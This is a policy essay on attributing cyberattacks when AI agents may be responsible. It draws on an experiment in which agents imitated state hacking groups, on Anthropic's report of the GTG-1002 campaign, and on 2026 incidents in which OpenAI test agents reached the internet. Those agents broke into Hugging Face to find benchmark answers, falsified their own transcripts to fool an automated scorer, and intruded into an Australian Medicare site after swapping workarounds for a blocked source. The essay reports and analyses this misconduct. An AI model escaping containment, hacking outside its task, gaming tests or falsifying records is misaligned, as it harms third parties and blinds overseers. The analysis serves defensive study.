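The researchers compared each agent's behaviour with the MITRE profile of its assigned group. Precision is the share of the agent's techniques that appear in the profile. Recall is the share of the profile's techniques that the agent used. If a profile lists 50 techniques and the agent uses 20, of which 14 are on the list, precision is 70% and recall is 28%.

These are the precision figures for the attacks on the company:

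| Imitated group | Believed to work for | Techniques observed | Techniques also in the profile | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APT29 | Russian foreign intelligence | 41 | 33 | 80% |
| APT28 | Russian military intelligence | 45 | 32 | 71% |
| APT41 | The Chinese state | 42 | 27 | 64% |
| APT44 | Russian military intelligence | 42 | 25 | 60% |
| Lazarus | North Korean intelligence | 38 | 21 | 55% |

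Recall was much lower. Even after the researchers excluded techniques that the test networks could not support, the agents used only 4% to 34% of the techniques in their groups' profiles. Low recall would not necessarily expose an imitator, because a profile collects techniques from many operations over many years, and the real group would also use only some of them in any one attack.

Precision is hard to interpret because groups share many techniques. The profiles of APT28, APT29 and APT41 all include trying common passwords on many accounts and exploiting flaws in public-facing software. An agent with no assigned group would match each of these profiles to some extent, but every run had an assigned group, so there is no baseline. The figures also compare each agent only with the group it imitated. If, for example, the Lazarus agent matched Lazarus at 55% but APT28 at 60%, an analyst might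 blame Russia, and the imitation would have failed.

The paper's tables suggest that this problem is real. Balassone and colleagues cite one late-stage behaviour each for APT28, APT29 and APT41 as a sign that the agents were imitating their assigned groups, but each behaviour also appeared in at least one other group's runs. For example, logging in with stolen password hashes, the behaviour cited for APT28, also appears in runs for APT41, APT44 and Lazarus.

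### Impersonation and sameness

*Synthetic APTs* concludes that AI undermines attribution based on TTPs, but it gives two reasons that are hard to reconcile. The abstract claims that people could plausibly mistake the agents for the real groups, while the discussion says that the agents bore little resemblance to their assigned profiles and were too generic for a defender to tell apart.

The evidence that the agents behave alike is stronger. In every run, they started with the same kinds of scanning and password guessing. In 8 of the 10 attacks on the company, they took over the defender's own tool for managing its machines and sent commands through it, though none of the profiles had suggested doing so. The researchers argue that agents with the same training and the same public tools will behave alike, whoever sends them.

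If impersonation works, Arvia's analysts will confidently blame Belmark. If all attackers look alike, careful analysts will say that they can't identify the attacker from the TTPs. That is safer, but Arvia's leaders will then fall back on whatever they suspected beforehand, as in the earlier calculation where imitation was easy.

### What the experiment left out

Most of the researchers work for companies with a stake in the subject. Alias Robotics developed the agent software and one of the defenders, and Cyber Ranges supplied the test networks. The paper declares no competing interests. These ties are no reason to dismiss the results, but the claim that individuals can now operate like state hacking groups needed a harder test.

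The researchers didn't run an obvious test of the imitation, which would be to mix the agents' logs with those of real intrusions and ask experienced analysts to name the culprits. Instead, the AI model sorted its own actions into MITRE's categories, and a human supervisor checked the results. All the attacks used one model and one set of agent software. A preliminary repeat on different software reproduced the profiles of APT28 and APT29, but two of the researchers belong to the group that developed that software.

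Real investigators would also have more evidence than TTPs. The researchers found no custom malware in any of the runs, and no attempts to destroy or falsify evidence. Malware was important evidence in both the South Korean and the Olympic cases. The experiment also had no rented servers or payments to trace, and no informants.

The imitation lacked much of what one real operation had. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking hacker whom public reporting links to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for APT29. The hacker had two families of custom Windows malware, a phishing platform and tools for attacking phones. An analyst who knew about these tools would have had good reason to doubt the imitation. But the case also shows that malware is becoming a less stable clue to an attacker's identity, because the hacker's AI agents automatically rebuilt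 it whenever a security product detected it.

Skill is also becoming a weaker clue to who carried out an attack. Investigators have long treated sophistication as a sign of state involvement, as CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* explains, but Anthropic now considers it unreliable. In one of its cases, a lone French-speaking activist used AI to attack European political parties, media and think tanks. In another, a group that included two undergraduates at a university in Hunan, China, used AI agents to find more than a dozen possible unknown flaws in network equipment in a month. Stuxnet's sophistication helped narrow the list of suspects, but that reasoning will be less reliable for future attacks.

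But Anthropic knew a lot about those undergraduates because the group had been hacking through its product. It knew, for example, that one of them had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing at another.

### Developers' logs and the GTG-1002 campaign

A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can record what each customer asks for and what the model does in response, which gives investigators a new source of evidence. In Solar Sunrise, investigators worked backwards from the victims' computers, whereas an AI developer may be able to start with the attacker's account. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyber activity.

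In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected somebody using Claude Code, its AI coding agent, to break into other organisations. The company spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign, which had about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A few of the intrusions succeeded. In November, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company called GTG-1002, and estimated that AI had done 80–90% of the tactical work.

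The report named China without explaining how Anthropic knew. Jacob Klein, who leads the company's threat intelligence team, gave some reasons in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. The hackers' infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and their targets fitted the goals of China's Ministry of State Security. In the logs, the hackers mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and apparently stopped for a Chinese holiday. Klein said he had other evidence that he could not disclose.

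Most of this is ordinary attribution evidence. The logs added an unusually clear record of working hours, but Rid and Buchanan had already warned that such patterns are easy to fake. The overlap in infrastructure might be more convincing, but Anthropic didn't publish the details.

Several critics objected to this secrecy. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, which are traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' computers, that other organisations could search for in their own records. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, pointed out that defenders could not tell whether they had been victims too without these indicators. He contrasted the report with a recent advisory on Chinese espionage from the United States and its partners, which included detailed indicators.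 The Stack quoted a consultant who found no "attribution hint" in the report either. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology companies and research labs.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, thought it odd that Chinese state hackers would use a major American model, whose developer was likely to notice them, when they could have built one in-house. She suggested that "they did want to be seen", perhaps to send Washington a message. The choice of model would also fit a third party that wanted Washington to blame China. Saade did not suggest this, and Klein's undisclosed evidence may rule it out, but outsiders cannot check. That is tolerable in an espionage case where nobody is about to retaliate by force, but after a deadly blackout, Arvia's government would need to see the evidence, and Belmark would demand to see it too.

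AI can also shorten an investigation. Anthropic used Claude extensively to analyse the data from GTG-1002, which supports Lohn's suggestion that AI could help investigators with large amounts of evidence. But *Synthetic APTs* cites research by Mezzi and colleagues, who found that language models attribute attacks inconsistently and with too much confidence, particularly when they have few labelled examples to learn from.

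### Stolen keys and private models

Developers' logs can also point to the wrong customer. Programs connect to a commercial model with an API key, a kind of password that bills usage to a customer's account. Anthropic warns that if a hacker steals the key, the hacker's activity will appear in the records as the key owner's. The French-speaking activist rotated between stolen keys to blend in with their owners' traffic. In another case, criminals used a stolen key for about three weeks. If hackers had attacked Arvia's grid with a key stolen from a defence contractor in Belmark, the developer's first report might have strengthened the case against Belmark.

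Intermediaries cause a similar problem. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic has accused the Chinese AI companies Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly forwarding some of their customers' requests to Claude. Anthropic might then see only the intermediary's account and have to infer who sent the request.

An attacker can avoid leaving logs with a developer by using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. The only logs would then be the attacker's own, and investigators would have to seize or hack those machines to get them. Open models are not far behind commercial ones, according to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI*, a paper by staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory. A government planning a false flag operation would have an obvious reason to use an open model, so developers' logs may be least useful when the provocation is deliberate.

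So far, though, some capable hackers have accepted the risk of using commercial models. The Russian operation linked to APT29 relied on Claude for everything from phishing to sorting stolen data, presumably because the convenience or quality was worth the risk. All the attacks in *Synthetic APTs* also used a commercial model, so the experiment doesn't show that an open model could imitate the groups equally well. A hacker who repeated it on real networks would risk leaving a record with an American company.

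The Los Alamos researchers also warn that future AI systems might make confident attribution impossible, by producing cyberattacks that nobody can trace or by spreading disinformation about who was responsible, but they don't test this. The experiment and Anthropic's cases support a narrower conclusion, that TTPs and skill are becoming weaker evidence while other clues still work.

### Telling an agent from a human team

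Arvia's investigators would want to know whether people or an AI agent had carried out the attack. Anthropic gave two reasons for thinking AI had done most of the work in GTG-1002. At its peak, the campaign made thousands of requests, several per second, which is too fast for people. The model also took in far more data than it wrote, which suggested that it was analysing the stolen material itself rather than explaining it to somebody.

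Both observations came from the developer's logs. A victim could also notice an attack's speed, but ordinary hacking scripts are fast too. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, said it was still unclear which tasks AI had accelerated and which could have been done with standard tools. The experts in Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* also questioned how autonomous the operation was.

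The similar behaviour in *Synthetic APTs* might become a way to recognise AI agents, but no human team attacked the same networks for comparison, and a skilled person might also have thought of taking over the defender's management tool. Errors might also reveal an agent. In GTG-1002, Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, so a victim might see an intruder trying passwords that had never existed, but this would look much like ordinary guessing. Activity that doesn't follow office hours would also suggest an agent, since agents can work at night, but so can hackers in another time zone.

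Even if investigators established that an AI agent had carried out the attack, they would still need to know whether anyone had ordered it. People chose GTG-1002's targets and built the software that coordinated the attacks, which Klein called the hardest part. They also reviewed Claude's work at four or more points. A misaligned agent acting without orders could leave the same traces on a victim's machines. The best evidence of whether someone ordered the attack would be the agent's instructions. Anthropic could see that GTG-1002's operators had falsely told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms, but Arvia would have to get the instructions from whoever ran the agent or supplied the model.

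## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

An agent's instructions can show whether anyone ordered an attack, but only if the company that holds them knows to look. In July 2026 OpenAI held its agents' instructions and detailed records of their attack on Hugging Face, but took more than a week to realise that it had them.

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well two of its models could exploit software flaws. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use, and the other was an unreleased research model, which did most of the damage. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards for the test and intended the agents to have no access to the internet or to each other. On 8 July some of them reached the internet anyway. From 11 to 13 July they broke into Hugging Face because they had inferred that it might hold material that would help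 them cheat on the test.

OpenAI later let three outside investigators examine the incident. Two were from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway.

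The two companies knew very different things during the incident. The table combines information from OpenAI's August technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in July | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Notices nothing, since the attack has not begun | Does not notice that its agents have reached the internet |
| 11–13 | Detects the intrusion and stops it | Does not notice the attack |
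| 16 | Discloses the break-in without knowing the culprit | Is still unaware of its own part |
| 17 | Hears from OpenAI as a worried customer | Asks whether the break-in affected its data |
| 19 | Is still investigating | Receives an alert about its own systems and sees no connection |
| 20 | Confirms that the two companies' evidence matches, and hears from OpenAI who was probably responsible | Finds that its agents were probably responsible, and tells Hugging Face |
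| 21 | Already knows from OpenAI | Names its models in public |

### What Hugging Face could see

Hugging Face correctly concluded that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the whole intrusion. Its log showed more than 17,000 events, including thousands of actions from many short-lived machines over a weekend. It also noticed that the attacker's software seemed to build on a tool for security research, which was close to the truth. A victim can therefore sometimes tell an agent from a human team, at least when the agent takes this many actions.

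Hugging Face could not tell from the log whose agents they were. In its disclosure, it said the attacker might have bypassed the safeguards on a commercial model or used an open-weight model that had none. It did not mention that the agents might have come from a developer's own test.

The intruder's choice of files was another clue. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, told *The Wall Street Journal* that it had browsed cybersecurity datasets rather than anything a human attacker could sell, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. Hugging Face later established that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to contain test problems and solutions. In hindsight, the agents seem to have been looking for the answers to a test. An investigator who didn't know that might have ruled out an ordinary criminal and considered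 governments, since a spy agency could also want a collection of software exploits.

Hugging Face was lucky to have more evidence than most victims, who have only the records on their own machines. While stopping the attack, it recovered some of the agents' logs from an outside computer they were using as a base. It eventually reconstructed about 17,600 actions and matched some of them to answers submitted in the test, according to the timeline quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

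Hugging Face also had trouble finding an AI model to read the logs. Two Anthropic models refused because the logs were full of real attack commands. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own servers, and finished the work in hours when it would have expected it to take days.

Hugging Face's use of a Chinese model to analyse the evidence had no diplomatic consequences because the attacker was American. If suspicion had fallen on China, critics could have objected to the model's origin. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) argues against banning Chinese models but accepts that they could contain hidden flaws that someone could exploit later. Running the model on private servers protects the data but does not rule out a biased analysis. Hugging Face could have answered the objection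 by repeating the analysis with a different model, if it could find one that would do the task.

### Nobody publicly blamed a state

Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement and named no country in its disclosure. Nobody seems to have publicly accused a government in the five days between that disclosure and OpenAI coming forward. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) focused on the novelty of an AI-led attack. Fortune (2026) mentioned fears about China's progress in AI, but in connection with the model Hugging Face had used to defend itself.

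The third link in the chain therefore never formed. Hugging Face had no reason to guess at a culprit, and a wrong guess would have embarrassed it and might have offended some of its users. The harm was also modest. The agents took credentials and some internal data, but Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models. No official had to explain to the public an emergency such as hospitals losing power. Hugging Face went five days without knowing who was responsible and did not name a culprit, but that is weak evidence about what a government would do after a disaster.

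### How OpenAI recognised its own agents

Hugging Face had just announced the break-in when OpenAI contacted it on 17 July to ask, as any other customer might, whether the intruder had obtained OpenAI's data.

Two days later, OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity by agents on its own research systems. Its staff investigated and found files that agents had stored in an account on another company's service. The files included credentials for Hugging Face, so OpenAI contacted it again on 20 July to have them cancelled. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the attack. In its own investigation, it had also found the same storage account and the name of one of OpenAI's servers. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls the discovery about the credentials his favourite detail.

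Hugging Face already had evidence pointing to OpenAI, but had reasonably not concluded that OpenAI was responsible. The server's name could have meant that a hacker had broken into OpenAI first and was using its machines, as Turla used Iran's. OpenAI's files were also ambiguous on their own, because they did not show that anyone had used the credentials in the attack Hugging Face had announced. The match between the two sets of records resolved both doubts. It was also more convincing than a confession, because each company had collected its evidence before it knew what the other had.

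The correction time was about nine days, counting from the first intrusion into Hugging Face on 11 July. Hugging Face confirmed that it learned of OpenAI's responsibility only in the week of the announcement (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Paganini (2026) relays a Reuters report that OpenAI noticed only well after Hugging Face had contained the threat and someone had alerted the FBI. An OpenAI spokeswoman complained of "several inaccuracies" but did not reply when Reuters asked what they were, according to a passage reproduced on the link blog skybrian-links. OpenAI's technical report later supported the main point of the Reuters report, putting twelve days between the agents' first access to the internet and the discovery of their role.

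The discovery also depended on luck. The agents set off the alert of 19 July by attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, six days after the break-in at Hugging Face had ended. If they had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI would not have had that alert as a reason to look. It might still have found out once Hugging Face asked about the server, but nobody can say how long that would have taken.

Hugging Face's openness also helped the investigation. A defence ministry might have kept the break-in secret and thanked OpenAI for the warning about its credentials without mentioning that it had already replaced them. OpenAI would then have known that its agents had collected the ministry's passwords, but not that the agents had used them. The investigation would have been harder still if OpenAI had also been hiding something.

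OpenAI could have learned more about its agents' activity, and sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signals that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. Its agents had been communicating without permission since May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged their activity, and the staff on duty traced it to ExploitGym but advised that the test did not need to stop. Another alarm on 5 July led OpenAI to take a compromised system offline, but the people in charge of incident response did not understand what the agents had been doing. Testing resumed on 7 July, the day before agents reached the internet again. OpenAI has since acknowledged that some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response.

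### What the agents did to their records

OpenAI could identify its agents because it had records of what they did, but the agents had tried to falsify some of those records. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in about 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts they examined, so an agent might appear to have taken one action when it had taken another.

In the cases the investigators saw, the agents' written reasoning was about the automated scorer that would mark their test. They expected it to check how they had reached their answers, and wanted to make cheating look like honest work. They were not trying to frame anybody, and apparently not trying to deceive people at all. The falsifications the investigators found were small trials. Some agents also wanted to rewrite earlier parts of their records, but there was no evidence that any had succeeded by 13 July.

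Wijk and colleagues could not, however, rule out that they had missed more sophisticated falsification. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to rely on AI agents for much of the reading, and these were often unreliable. A small fraction of the activity was also missing from their data. They did not examine how OpenAI handled its investigation, because that was outside the agreed scope. The account of what OpenAI knew between 17 and 20 July therefore comes mainly from OpenAI, although Hugging Face's evidence supports the central conclusion.

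False records would matter much more if they hid the link to the victim. OpenAI might then have checked its logs, found no sign of Hugging Face, and sincerely denied involvement. The logs recovered from the outside computer could have exposed the mistake, which is a good reason for investigators to look for copies that the agents' operator does not control.

The explanation of the agents' motives changed even though OpenAI had their written reasoning. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents had gone to Hugging Face to get the solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents had mainly wanted to find out how the scorer worked, since many of them already believed that their tasks were impossible to solve honestly. The Record also noted that the two companies' first accounts of how the intruder got in differed materially. None of this casts doubt on who was responsible,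 but a government that distrusted OpenAI could have found it suspicious, as Pakistan did when India changed its account of its stray missile.

### If the developer had been foreign, slow or silent

Stella Biderman, who runs the non-profit AI research group EleutherAI, told *The Washington Post*, "If this was a Chinese model, it would be considered an act of cyberwarfare." The security expert Bruce Schneier also thought the same attack by a Chinese company's model would be an international crisis.

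The reaction to such an accident may be milder than predicted. When Anthropic blamed Chinese state hackers for the GTG-1002 campaign in 2025, critics argued over the evidence, but nobody treated the campaign as the start of a war. If Washington can tolerate deliberate espionage, it can presumably tolerate a comparable accident. However, an accident adds confusion about whether the attack was espionage or preparation for something worse.

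If the attack had instead come from a Chinese laboratory, and Hugging Face had found that laboratory's server in its evidence, it would have been correct to attribute the attack to the laboratory. American officials might then have gone further and blamed the Chinese government. The laboratory could have explained that its agents had escaped during a test, but this would have sounded like a cover story, particularly in July 2026, when hardly anyone had heard of such an escape.

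To be believed, the laboratory would have had to show its evidence to people who distrusted it. OpenAI gave the METR and Redwood researchers access to more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and let them work on its premises for six days, but it limited how much of the agents' raw reasoning they could publish, to protect its intellectual property. A Chinese company would have to let foreign investigators see commercial secrets, and perhaps get its government's permission first. An American company faces a milder version of this problem when its agent gets into a friendly government's systems, as an OpenAI agent did with Australia's Medicare portal in 2026.

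In the example of Arvia and Belmark, the president retaliated on the third day, so an answer that took as long as OpenAI's would have arrived about a week too late. OpenAI took that long even though it is a large company with its own security team and the victim had published a description of the attack. A direct line between governments, of the kind Washington and Beijing later discussed, could have carried the news faster, but it would not have helped OpenAI discover that its agents were responsible.

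A developer might also keep quiet. Schneier asked why prosecutors were not charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, America's main law against hacking, and compared the incident with the Morris worm, an earlier experiment that escaped. There are good arguments for holding companies responsible, but a company that expects charges has less reason to confess voluntarily. Silence would have been risky for OpenAI because Hugging Face already had the name of OpenAI's server, but it would have been much safer for a developer whose agents had left no such trace.

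### Wright's route from a blackout to war

Biderman's remark, and the fact that Hugging Face had not known who attacked it, led Robert Wright to his scenario in which an American blackout leads to war with China, possibly nuclear war. He described it on Twitter and then in his newsletter, NonZero. In the scenario, the non-state attackers might use Fable 5, a commercial Anthropic model, with its safeguards bypassed. A think-tank analyst with strong opinions supplies the circumstantial evidence against China, and the president attacks Chinese power grids because he thinks only retaliation in kind will stop the attacks.

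Shashank Joshi of *The Economist* doubted both that the wrong state would be blamed and that retaliation would spiral. A second critic, whom Wright described only as well known in AI policy, told him privately that "we wouldn't jump to a conclusion" if the culprit might be either China or a rogue AI.

Wright answered that "we" would not be deciding, and that a president might listen to a favourite broadcaster instead of his intelligence officials. He cited a report in *The Wall Street Journal* in which a senior official explained eleven consecutive days of bombing in Iran by saying that President Trump was in "revenge mode". Wright also warned Americans not to assume that Xi Jinping would be free to respond calmly, since Xi might feel he had to satisfy nationalists at home.

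The Iranian example is evidence about Trump's temper but not about misattribution, because he was not bombing Iran for something another country had done. It therefore supports the fourth link in Wright's chain more than the third. The two links are connected, though, because an angry president is less likely to ask for a second opinion on the evidence.

The Hugging Face incident is also an imperfect model for Wright's scenario, because OpenAI could recognise its own agents and had decided to disclose that they were responsible, whereas Wright's attackers would hide. But they would be using a commercial model, so Anthropic might have records of the account, as it did for the Chinese campaign in 2025. Anthropic took ten days to work out the extent of that campaign, which might be too long after a blackout, but it could give a preliminary warning sooner that the evidence did not point to Beijing.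 Wright's attackers could avoid leaving these records by using an open-weight model.

### How often cyber operations escalate

Substantial research supports Joshi's second point. In *The Myth of the Cyber Offense* (2019), Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen examined cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2016 and found that few were meant to have a dramatic effect and that attacks seldom provoked further attacks. Erica Lonergan and Shawn Lonergan reached a similar conclusion in *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace* (2023), using case studies of the United States and its main rivals.

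The Lonergans explain this restraint partly by the nature of the operations. Attackers usually work in secret, so a victim can choose not to respond in public. Attackers also cannot easily cause serious damage on demand, and the damage they do cause is normally much less than a bomb would cause. Governments also regard a lot of hacking as ordinary spying, which they do themselves.

Some of these restraints would be weaker in Wright's scenario. Nobody can keep a large blackout secret, and a government that has lost a power grid will not see the attack as spying. AI agents may also make damage easier to cause. At Hugging Face, the agents went from controlling a single machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. However, they were in a company's servers rather than a power grid, and they were not trying to break anything.

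The research is more reassuring about the last link of the chain than it might seem. Whether the accused state is guilty matters less here because the studies are about how victims respond, and an innocent state becomes a victim when its accuser retaliates. If Arvia hacked Belmark for something Belmark had not done, Belmark would be like any other country that suffered an unprovoked cyberattack, and such countries have very rarely responded with missiles. South Korea did not after either of the attacks described earlier. But hardly any past cyberattacks did as much harm as cutting the power to a capital, and Belmark would know that Arvia had done it on purpose.

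Joshi is therefore probably right about most incidents, including one like the break-in at Hugging Face. But Wright is asking about a rare case with heavy damage, a hidden culprit and an impulsive president, and a low average rate of escalation does not rule that out. Valeriano and Jensen's data end in 2016, just before Trump first took office, and they warned that a more aggressive American cyber policy could disrupt the pattern they had found.

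## The OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), about three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, one of OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The government did not notice, and OpenAI did not tell it until 10 September. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) called the break-in possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

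### A search for health statistics

OpenAI was testing an internal model, without the safeguards of its public products, on research questions about medical spending. Some of its agents were looking for how much the government spent on skin medicines in each part of the state of Victoria, according to Rios (2026), in *Open IA invade site com dados da saúde pública da Austrália*, which relays reporting by Australia's ABC News. They tried the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, but a security service blocked them. They then used a German programming wiki to swap workarounds, such as using proxy servers and guessing file names. About a dozen agents mentioned the institute more than 300 times, starting in May.

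The agent that broke into the Medicare site had also failed to get non-public data from the institute. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI's description of what the agent did next. The agent found that it could send commands to the Medicare server through the public interface for requesting reports, without an account or password. It read parts of some internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patients' records, deleted anything or given itself lasting access.

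The motive was easy to misread, even with OpenAI's explanation. OpenAI said its models were looking up answers for an internal evaluation, while Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he presumed the reasons were commercial, to check spending on particular medicines. The difference mattered little here, but a leader who suspected a hostile state could have presumed a more threatening motive.

### How the news reached Canberra

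| Stage | Date in 2026 | Days after the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| The agent enters the Medicare site | 18 June | 0 |
| OpenAI discovers the break-in | 11 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 10 September | 84 |
| Services Australia reads the email | 11 September | 85 |
| Australia's signals intelligence agency hears of it | 15 September | 89 |
| The prime minister's office hears of it | About 19 September | 93 |
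| Albanese announces it | 24 September, Australian time | 98 |

TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) gives the date of discovery. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI reviewed billions of past agent runs and found the break-in. Without that attack, OpenAI might have taken even longer to find it.

OpenAI then waited another 30 days. On 1 September its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, but they did not discuss the break-in, according to Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, which relays Guardian Australia. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reported that OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts". At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and said the company had learned to inform people even when it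 had only partial information.

The email went to a public mailbox for reporting security flaws. Staff checked it once a day, and it attracted hoaxes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email*. OpenAI had described the matter as a "security vulnerability", so the agency's staff first checked whether the flaw was real. This process was reasonable for a bug report but a poor way for a government to learn that a foreign company's agent had broken into its systems. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI's staff had thought of it as a technical problem and wanted to contact technical people.

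The correction time was 84 days if it ends when OpenAI told Services Australia, and 93 if it ends when the news reached the prime minister's office. A legal duty to report the break-in within 48 hours of discovering it could have cut the 84 days to 56, but any further reduction would have required OpenAI to discover the break-in sooner.

According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon said OpenAI now monitors models in training in real time, and that this allowed it to alert the state of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. Even a warning after 48 hours would have left Arvia's president only a day to reconsider before his strike, and less if the email had sat in a public mailbox.

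### What Australia noticed and how it responded

Australia suspected nobody because it had not noticed the intrusion. Kwon agreed at the hearing that the break-in "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. On 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the signals intelligence agency, published a notice about the risks shown by the Hugging Face attack. The agency did not yet know that an OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government website five weeks earlier.

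Besides OpenAI's records, there was evidence outside the company's control. Transluce, an American research organisation, found the agents' messages on the German wiki, where anyone could read them. But an investigator would have had little reason to search a German programming site for an explanation of an intrusion in Canberra, even if somebody had noticed it.

Albanese told Altman of Australia's "extreme concern". The government set up a taskforce, began a forensic investigation and considered whether anyone had committed a crime. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that in November the federal police said they had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. It also reports that Albanese described the hack as minor.

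On 10 November, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. It plans to create a regulator that can test AI models and fine companies, and to introduce a bill in 2027, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Albanese said the recommendations included mandatory reporting of misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents. But the published wording only asks the government to "consider" mandatory reporting, as Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) notes, and it sets no start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). The government did not publish the review's findings, so outsiders cannot check why its systems missed the agent.

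HeadTopics reports that under the plan, companies that disclose incidents promptly can expect some protection from penalties, which would reduce a developer's temptation to keep quiet. The government is also considering a new offence of failing to prevent serious misconduct by an AI system. To encourage disclosure, the protection will have to outweigh developers' fear of that offence.

### Other intrusions during AI tests

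OpenAI's agents obtained data from at least five Australian federal and state government websites, including the Medicare site. By early October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents involving misaligned agents. Transluce's records also show agents trying to get into systems at the University of New Mexico and Data USA, an American data service.

Other developers have had similar incidents. In May 2026, Google's Gemini model broke into the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, according to the Ukrainian outlet BZH. Anthropic's agents have also hacked other organisations' websites. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the Australian hearing that the company had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no break-ins at Australian government sites.

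Information Age reports that OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day on this search, using around 7,000 specialised chips to have AI models examine about 50 petabytes of data. A government that asked every developer whether its AI had caused a blackout might therefore wait a long time for reliable answers. Giving developers the address of the affected server and the hour of the attack would narrow the search and help a great deal, but the government would have to reveal those details to foreign companies.

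### Changing one fact at a time

The United States is Australia's ally, so Canberra had little reason to see the break-in as the start of something worse. Relations over technology were already tense because Australia had banned social media for children under 16 and refused AI companies an exemption from copyright law. But these disputes were about companies and their profits, and Australia treated the break-in largely as a company matter too. It was also easier to respond calmly because the break-in did little harm and OpenAI admitted to it.

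If the agent had instead broken into a Chinese ministry, the third link in the chain would have formed more easily. Chinese investigators who traced the break-in to American computers would have thought of American spies, who have an obvious interest in Chinese ministries. They would probably have trusted OpenAI's explanation no more than Washington would trust a Chinese laboratory's, particularly if OpenAI had sent it to a public mailbox 84 days late. China would still have been unlikely to retaliate by force, because governments are used to having their files stolen.

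The Medicare agent was trying commands on an unfamiliar server. If it had done the same on a hospital's computers, it could have stopped them by accident. Australia would then have started looking for a culprit immediately, while OpenAI might not have known for weeks that it was responsible. Few investigators would have thought of an escaped test in June 2026, and they had more familiar suspects, since the signals directorate says that hackers linked to China, Russia and North Korea have targeted Australia and its allies, according to The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat* (2026).

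If OpenAI had merely kept quiet about the Medicare break-in, probably nothing would have happened, because a government does not blame anyone for a break-in it hasn't noticed. Silence makes an attack's origin unclear, which is the second link, and this becomes dangerous when the damage is visible. If there had been a hospital failure, investigators might have found the agent's test file and a trail of proxy servers, with no company to explain them. Australia would probably still have consulted its allies before accusing anyone, as Poland did.

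### When a company's agent acts for a state

Even if the Chinese government had correctly identified the agent as OpenAI's, it would still have had to decide whether the United States was responsible for it. The usual legal reference is the Articles on State Responsibility, which the United Nations' International Law Commission completed in 2001. They are not a treaty, but courts and governments rely on them heavily.

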